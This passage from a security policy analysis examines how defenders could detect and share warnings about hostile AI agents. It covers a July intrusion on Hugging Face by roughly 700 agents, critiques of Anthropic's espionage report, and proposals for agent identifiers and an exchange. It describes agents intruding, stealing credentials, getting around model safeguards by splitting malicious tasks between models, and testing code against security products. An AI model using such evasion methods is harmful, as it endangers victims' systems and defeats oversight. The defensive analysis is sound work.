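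The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on Saturday 11 July to 01:38 on Sunday. The first came almost three hours before the agents had full control of any Hugging Face machine, and more than five and a half hours before they became administrators of several clusters. HiddenLayer says its monitoring identified the repositories during the incident, but it doesn't say when it understood what they were or when it contacted Hugging Face. A prompt warning might have given Hugging Face a second chance to respond that evening, but only if it reached a person, which the company's own alert that weekend apparently did not.

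The repositories also put Hugging Face at risk from other intruders. They contained a working credential for its cloud account, which the agents posted three to four hours before it expired, and a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone watching could have taken both. Quickly reporting a staging site like this therefore protects the victim even if nobody knows whether an agent or a person created it.

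The files show why fingerprints become outdated. The agents wrote the code for logging in to a cluster at least three separate times, and they rebuilt their encryption across four generations of tools. A fingerprint of one version would have missed the others, but a rule that detects the login itself might have caught all three versions of the login code.

HiddenLayer also describes much repetition. The agents used one exploit on six copies of the same program within six minutes and got the same result each time. They guessed file names one after another when a directory listing would have shown them all. HiddenLayer interprets this as the work of an actor with great ability and little memory, but allows that several instances may have been working in parallel. METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents took part, so parallel work probably caused at least some of the repetition.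 Repetition of that kind is a sign of poor coordination, and an attacker could reduce it by organising the agents better.

On the same day, the agents wrote competent encryption code and an eight-line credential stealer with almost no error handling. HiddenLayer concludes that defenders can't reliably judge an attacker's ability from a sample of its tools.

The study covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, and only the material that passed through two repositories, much of it encrypted. Its patterns are good candidates for indicators, but HiddenLayer did not test whether any of them would detect another agent, or measure how often they appear in the work of human intruders and legitimate agents.

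### The report that gave defenders nothing to search for

The dispute over Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign began as soon as the company published it on 13 November that year. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise and wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there’s nothing in the report." An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and a mapping to ATT&CK. The specialist also asked how a response team was supposed to identify an AI agent on its network.

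The complaint about indicators is correct. Anthropic's full report gives no addresses, domains, fingerprints or account names. It mentions network scanners, password crackers and other kinds of tool, but names no products. It describes request rates of several operations a second, but Anthropic measured those on its own service. The attackers had spread the work over about thirty targets, so a victim could not search its logs for that rate.

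Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. According to the report, Anthropic also notified authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Companies that had no agreement and were not notified had no indicators to search for. Outsiders cannot check what the recipients were given or whether it helped them.

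Beaumont's second criticism was that the techniques were off-the-shelf and detections for them already existed. If so, new indicators would have added less to prevention, because companies could have relied on their existing rules. The indicators would still have helped a company find out whether it was a victim, which mattered because banning the attackers' accounts did not remove their access to victims' networks. By November, about two months after the discovery, many of the addresses were probably too old to be worth blocking but still useful for searching September's logs.

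Volexity's report on UTA0388, published a month earlier, included both indicators and descriptions of the group's methods. It shows that a company can discuss an attacker's use of AI and still give defenders something to search for.

### What the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes

In their May 2026 report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose three connected measures, one that would make legitimate agents easier to recognise and two that would spread warnings about hostile ones.

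#### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is a signed digital token that contains a lasting number, the name of the organisation responsible for the agent, and a list of what the agent may do. When the agent presents the token to a company, the company can check in a registry whether the number is valid.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The insurer checks the agent's token against the registry and lets it in. The agent then requests a patient's past records, which its token doesn't cover. The insurer blocks it, calls the hospital named in the token, and warns the healthcare ISAC about that agent's number. The hospital discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. Without the token, the insurer would have known only that some program was requesting records.

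The identifier would help least against the intruders described in earlier sections. An attacker who runs a model privately has no reason to give it a token, and an agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look like a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most agents on attackers' own machines would go unidentified, but argue that a missing token would become a useful sign once enough legitimate agents carried one.

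That could take a long time. Dozens of incompatible systems are emerging, and some identify only the organisation, not the individual agent. Current systems are also better at proving who issued a token than what the agent is or does. The report recommends starting with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, and suggests that governments require identifiers there or help pay for them.

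#### A common format for alerts

AI companies already publish accounts of misuse, but each decides what to include and when to publish. Mittelsteadt and colleagues find that these accounts often name a product without its version, leave out how the attackers organised their agents, and make claims about automation, such as Anthropic's figure of 80–90%, without defining them.

An alert under the proposed standard would state the exact model, the software that directed it, how the attackers got around the model's safeguards, and how much of the work was automated. Each alert would come in two forms, one for people to read and one for security software to load. Techniques and tool use would have higher priority than addresses and fingerprints. An industry group would write the first version of the standard quickly, and an established standards body could take over later.

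Giving addresses low priority makes sense for long-term detection, but they should rank higher while an attack is in progress. Sharing an address that is useful for six hours can protect another target during that time. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence in July, the matching details were credentials, a hostname and a storage account, all ordinary indicators.

#### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

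The third proposal is a new organisation, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), in which AI developers and cloud companies would pool what they see. It would work in three steps:

1. Members send in signs of hostile agents, either as reports or through sensors at the points where customers' requests enter their systems.
2. Analysts, with the help of AI, look for connections between signs from different members.
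3. The exchange warns the companies affected, passes indicators to ISACs and national response teams, and may coordinate members' efforts to shut the attack down.

ISACs mainly protect their own members, whereas ACE would have a duty to protect the public and would work across industries and borders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues model it on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google helped to launch in 2024 to fight online fraud. The exchange has grown from 40 million shared signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of them were new to the recipients. This is good evidence that competitors will share data about a common problem, but it doesn't show that the recipients caught more fraud. A list of scam websites is also much less sensitive than a customer's conversations with an AI model.

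Nobody has settled who would pay for ACE or govern it. The report favours an industry-run body with government sponsorship, and names the United States as the most natural sponsor.

### The American AI-ISAC and other exchanges

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the administration wanted "to get that relationship right" with the industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that at the same event Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

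The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched by early December, and it has become less clear who is responsible for the subject. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House left CISA out of the task force, and that experts think this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 12 November a US task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The government was therefore still looking for ways to get the reports that an AI-ISAC would share.

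An organization already uses the name, but it seems to be unrelated to the government's plan. It announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release for a webinar that October.

AI developers share some security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it a possible home for the alert standard, but note that it has few members, all American, and that its work also covers subjects such as biosecurity. Its membership rules exclude cloud companies that don't develop or deploy frontier models. In a smaller effort, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot in September 2026 with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments, to explore how AI can improve those governments' defences. The pilot could give small public bodies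 better tools, but it isn't an exchange of agent indicators.

### The case for sharing

No single organisation could see the whole July intrusion. OpenAI had records of its agents' reasoning, Hugging Face had its server logs, and HiddenLayer had copies of the tools. More evidence was on the outside server that the agents used as a base. Evidence from any of these sources could have given investigators a useful question to ask about another.

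Attackers can also deliberately split their work between models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to get AI models to write malicious code. They succeeded about 3% of the time with either of two models alone, and 43% of the time when they divided the task between the two. This suggests that each provider may see only requests that look acceptable, although the study tested the models' safeguards and not the providers' monitoring.

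Sharing should help most when an attacker has many targets at once. Suppose agents attack 30 companies, and each company has an independent 10% chance of noticing in time. On average, three companies would notice and 27 would not. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

so a good exchange would almost always have a warning to pass on. This overstates the benefit if the companies buy the same products and so have the same blind spots. The warning also has to arrive in time. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours, and an exchange that needed a day to approve an alert would have protected nobody from it.

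### The objections and their replies

#### Agents change what they do

An agent can rewrite its tools and change its addresses, so an indicator may no longer match the intruder by the time another defender uses it. The usual answer is to share descriptions of behaviour that the attack depends on. This is sound, but it weakens the case for indicators specific to agents, because human intruders largely behave the same way. Comments in code and clumsy repetition are more distinctive of agents, but they are also easier for an attacker to remove.

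The agent-specific part of an alert is most useful for deciding what to do after the first containment step. If one victim reports signs of an agent, others can expect the intruder to try another route when blocked, and the model's provider can look for the account behind the intrusion.

#### Publication helps attackers

Attackers and their agents read security research. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker's agents searched security research for new techniques and then tested malicious code against several security products. If defenders publish a detailed description of how to spot an agent, attackers could add it to such tests within days.

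Private sharing reduces this risk, and it was Anthropic's answer to its critics. But it leaves companies outside the sharing group unprotected, and they often have the weakest defences. A sensible compromise is to send addresses and account data to affected organisations and trusted exchanges within hours, then publish the behaviour once defenders have had time to write rules. The addresses can be published later for anyone who needs to search old logs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues similarly suggest borrowing from how researchers time the disclosure of software flaws.

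#### Legitimate agents get blocked

Sharing an indicator also spreads its false positives. For illustration, suppose a company's own agents run 10,000 sessions a day and a shared indicator wrongly flags 1% of them. That company would get 100 false alerts a day, and 1,000 similar companies using the indicator would get 100,000 a day in total.

Defenders can address this by following Elastic's advice to treat such signs only as context for other alerts. An exchange could also require members to test each indicator on ordinary activity before sharing it. Identifiers would help companies recognise their approved agents, although a hijacked agent would still carry a valid identifier.

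#### The law discourages it

A company that reports an intrusion may worry about lawsuits, regulators and rivals. AI providers also have to consider privacy, because their most useful evidence may include customers' private conversations. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with keeping detailed records in case they help an investigation.

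American legal protection has been unreliable. The main law protecting companies that share threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in February that Congress had extended it only to 30 January, and that House spending bills included a further extension to 30 September. In mid-November, EconoTimes described it as again close to expiring. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a new forum for the government and critical industries. But according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the forum's charter omits the liability protections of the council it replaced. Those protections had let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble.

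The existing exchanges in finance and electricity show that companies can overcome these obstacles, at least for ordinary network data. AI providers could avoid some of the privacy problem by sharing an attacker's addresses and tools but not the conversations. Researchers are also working on ways for an exchange to learn that two reports concern the same agent without learning which companies sent them. Companies would still need a stable law with either method, because their lawyers will want to know in advance what protection the company has, and nobody has time to negotiate that during an incident.

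### A trial that could settle it

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend piloting ACE's sensors with a small group of members from several industries. The pilot would reveal technical, legal and competitive obstacles, but it would need a comparison group to show whether shared indicators improve detection.

A better test would start with authorised attacks by AI agents on a few volunteer companies. Researchers would extract indicators from those attacks and give them to a random half of a second group of companies. The other half would get only the usual threat information. The same kinds of agents would then attack every company in the second group, without the security teams knowing when. The researchers would record how many companies detected the attack, how long they took to contain the intruder, and how many legitimate agents they blocked.

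Human testers and a simple script should attack some of the companies too. If the indicators flagged these attackers as often as they flagged the agents, the indicators would be useful for detecting intruders but not specific to AI. The researchers could measure how long the indicators stay useful by changing the agents' model and instructions every week. They could also show the indicators to half of the attacking agents, to measure how much publishing them would help attackers evade detection.

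The trial would have to be fairly large. If 30% of companies normally noticed the agents and the indicators raised this to 60%, researchers would need about 42 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 30% to 40%, they would need more than 350 in each half.

A much easier first step is to turn the patterns in HiddenLayer's files into rules and run them on several months of logs from companies that use many coding agents and know of no intrusion. If the rules flagged hundreds of ordinary sessions a day, defenders could reject them without staging an attack.
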